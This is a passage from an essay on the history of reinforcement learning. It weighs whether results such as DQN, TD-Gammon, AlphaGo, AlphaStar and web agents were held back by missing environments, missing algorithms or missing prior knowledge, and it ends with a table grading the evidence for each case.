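DeepMind had reported one DQN run per game, so Liang and colleagues compared that run with the median of their 24 runs. The linear program scored higher in 21 of 49 games. DQN had reached at least 75 percent of the human score in 29 games, and the linear program's median run did so in 20. The linear program needed no GPU and processed 280 to 1,500 frames a second on a desktop processor, so 200 million frames took about 1.5 to 8.3 days.

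DeepMind had also picked the best version of each network from any point in training, which favored DQN. When Machado and colleagues retested both programs on 60 games under the same rules, each program did better in the same number of games. After 10 million frames, DQN was ahead in fewer than a fifth of the games. Machado and colleagues still judged DQN and its successors the best methods overall, because later versions had improved on the original.

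A learning rule from 1994 nearly matched DQN once it had the games and enough practice, which looks like strong evidence that researchers already had a good enough algorithm. But Liang and colleagues took each of their three improvements from DQN's network: its convolutions, its four-frame input and its small filters. Researchers had been designing features for these games since 2010, and none of the earlier sets did as well.

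Between 2010 and 2013, researchers working on Atari games therefore lacked a good way to represent the screen. It didn't have to be a deep network, and it would have run on ordinary processors, but someone had to think of it. An environment finished in 2005 would have given people five more years to find one.

The answer is clearer for MuJoCo, where the results depended on the algorithm. TRPO learned to hop and walk forward in the simulator, but the natural policy gradient, a method from 2002, never did.

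### Simulators that came before the method

Backgammon can be simulated without an emulator or a game company's permission. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) notes that the board, legal moves and outcome are easy to simulate, as they are in Go and chess. Hans Berliner's program BKG, developed in the 1970s, won a short match against the world champion in 1979, so researchers had working backgammon software at least 12 years before TD-Gammon first played top players in late 1991. TD-Gammon's learning method, Richard Sutton's TD(λ), was only three years old at that point.

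TD-Gammon's network looks at a position and estimates the chances of each outcome. The program rolls the dice, scores every legal move with the network and plays the best one for whichever side is moving. After each move it changes the weights by

α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) × (∇Y_t + λ∇Y_{t−1} + λ²∇Y_{t−2} + …),

where Y_t is the estimate at step t, ∇Y_t is the change in the weights that most increases that estimate, and α is a small constant. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the program concludes that its last estimate was too low and raises it. With λ = 0.7 it also corrects the estimate before that, 70 percent as strongly, and the one before that, 49 percent as strongly. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of Y_{t+1}.

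With random weights, TD-Gammon played games that lasted hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 to 60. After a few thousand games, the network had learned basic tactics. After 200,000 games, it was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and the network improved further.

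| Version | Games against top players | Net points lost | Loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

This case contradicts the essay's pattern, and Wissner-Gross does not include it. The program used a new algorithm with an old simulator and no dataset of expert games.

The new algorithm may not have been essential either. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) trained a similar network by hill-climbing, about the simplest method available. They started with a champion network whose weights were all zero, added random noise to make a challenger, and had the two play a few games. If the challenger won clearly, they moved the champion's weights 5 percent of the way toward the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40 percent of its games against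 a moderately good public program.

That is far below TD-Gammon's level, and when Pollack and Blair repeated the experiment ten times, only one run succeeded until they changed how the challenges got harder. The result still suggests that backgammon is unusually well suited to self-play. The dice lead players into varied positions, even random play eventually ends, and a single roll can reverse who is winning. Before TD-Gammon, the field already had a simulator but may have lacked fast computers or someone willing to try.

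The same approach did much worse in Go, which has no dice. Schraudolph and colleagues added randomness to the choice of moves in 1994, but 22 more years passed before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Before that match, most experts thought such a win was another 15 to 20 years away, according to CNA, an American research organization. They probably would not have expected so long a wait if Go had lacked only an environment.

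The original StarCraft is harder to judge. Facebook's reinforcement learning work on the game came seven years after BWAPI's release, but Game Developer's *A Brief History of RTS AI Research* notes that the closed game made it difficult to automate training. Better access might have attracted learning researchers earlier, but A3C's defeats in StarCraft II make it doubtful that their agents would have won full games.

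### The environments that people forget

Wissner-Gross started with famous advances and then looked for the dataset each one used. An advance needed both a suitable dataset and a suitable algorithm to become famous, so such a list can't show how many good datasets led to no advance.

ORTS, Wargus, BWAPI and Universe did not lead to any result comparable to DQN. The first three let researchers experiment with strategy games, and Game Developer dates the first reinforcement learning in Wargus to 2005. Universe offered a thousand environments at once. This list leaves out environments that nobody finished or wrote about, so the share that failed is probably higher than it suggests.

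The same bias affects the dates of algorithms. After a success, it is easy to find a 20-year-old algorithm that it built on, while nobody counts the equally old algorithms that never worked on anything large. Some algorithms might also have succeeded years earlier if a suitable environment had existed. Those cases would support the claim that results waited for environments, but they leave no record.

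### Prior knowledge as the missing part

Shunyu Yao, who worked on early agents built from language models, argues in *The Second Half* (2025) that both sides of this debate overlooked priors, meaning what an agent knows before it starts. Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors. Researchers long treated the algorithm as the most important part. OpenAI then tried to turn the digital world into environments with Gym, Universe and World of Bits. It succeeded at Dota 2 but never came close to an agent that could use a computer or the web, and agents trained in one domain couldn't transfer their skills to another.

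Yao argues that the missing part was language pre-training, which had nothing to do with reinforcement learning, but that it was not enough by itself. In 2019 Yao trained a language model to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and then could not play a new one. By contrast, a person who reads that a dungeon is dangerous thinks of looking for a weapon. Yao concluded that the agent should be able to reason in words before it acts.

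Giving an agent the freedom to think ought to make learning harder. Yao compares it to choosing between two boxes, one empty and one holding $1 million. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but adding infinitely many empty boxes reduces that average to zero. Most possible thoughts are as useless as the empty boxes, but a pre-trained model can still learn because training on human writing has made it more likely to produce useful ones. Yao thinks that once the priors and this kind of reasoning are in place, the choice of algorithm may be the most trivial part.

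The history of web agents fits the view that agents need prior knowledge as well as an environment. World of Bits provided a working environment for web tasks in 2017, but useful agents for those tasks arrived only after large language models. Karpathy came to the same view. AlphaStar supports it too if human game records count as prior knowledge, because without them it did worse than the weakest built-in opponent.

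But Yao's explanation doesn't cover most of the earlier landmark results. TD-Gammon's first experiments, DQN, TRPO's walkers and OpenAI Five all started from random weights. Prior knowledge would probably have reduced the practice they needed, but they succeeded without it because a program could repeat a game or an attempt at walking as often as necessary. Yao's argument is strongest for tasks like using a website, where random actions almost never earn a reward.

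The best reply is that priors moved the bottleneck rather than removing it, since a pre-trained model still needs tasks and a way to grade its attempts before reinforcement learning can improve it. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Will Brown of Prime Intellect says the practical problem is constructing tasks, worlds and scoring methods that stay useful in situations their designers didn't foresee. Brown's company offers environments, so he has an interest in saying this. But Yao reaches a similar conclusion, that researchers should now put more effort into defining problems and measuring success.

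Castro, unlike Yao, thinks researchers focused too much on environments and too little on understanding their agents. Both criticisms can be fair. Researchers wrote hundreds of papers trying to raise scores on the same Atari games, but few built new environments or asked whether the scores meant anything outside those games.

### How strong the evidence is in each case

A team that can build its own environment has to wait no longer than it takes to build one. DeepMind could probably have done this for Atari. The 2015 paper credits nine people with creating the testing platform and four with developing and testing the algorithms. Two of the nine, Bellemare and Veness, also co-wrote the ALE paper. If Naddaf had never written ALE, DeepMind could presumably have adapted Stella itself. It couldn't do the same with StarCraft II because only Blizzard had the source code.

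| Case | Evidence that the result waited for an environment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | None | Good backgammon software existed at least 12 years earlier |
| Go | None | The rules were easy to simulate, and early learning programs still played poorly |
| Atari | Weak for DQN, moderate for good play by any method | The environment was three years old, but a 1994 learning rule later came close to DQN |
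| Walking in MuJoCo | Weak | An older algorithm failed in the same engine |
| Original StarCraft | Weak | Access was poor, but learning methods also failed in the better environment that followed |
| StarCraft II | Strong for a wait of about a year | DeepMind needed Blizzard's software and replays, but the first agents lost even with the software |
| Dota 2 | Strong for a wait of a few months | Learning began as soon as the connection worked, and computing time then set the pace |
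| Web tasks in Universe | None | The environment came years before a capable agent |
| Language-model agents | Moderate, and still disputed | Laboratories pay heavily for new environments, but nobody has published a test that separates their effect from better models and more computing |

The lack of a StarCraft II interface could hardly have delayed AlphaStar by much more than a year. A3C dates from 2016 and the transformer, a central part of AlphaStar's network, from 2017. If Blizzard had released its interface in 2012, researchers would have had a fast StarCraft II and millions of games to learn from, but they would still have had to invent much of AlphaStar.
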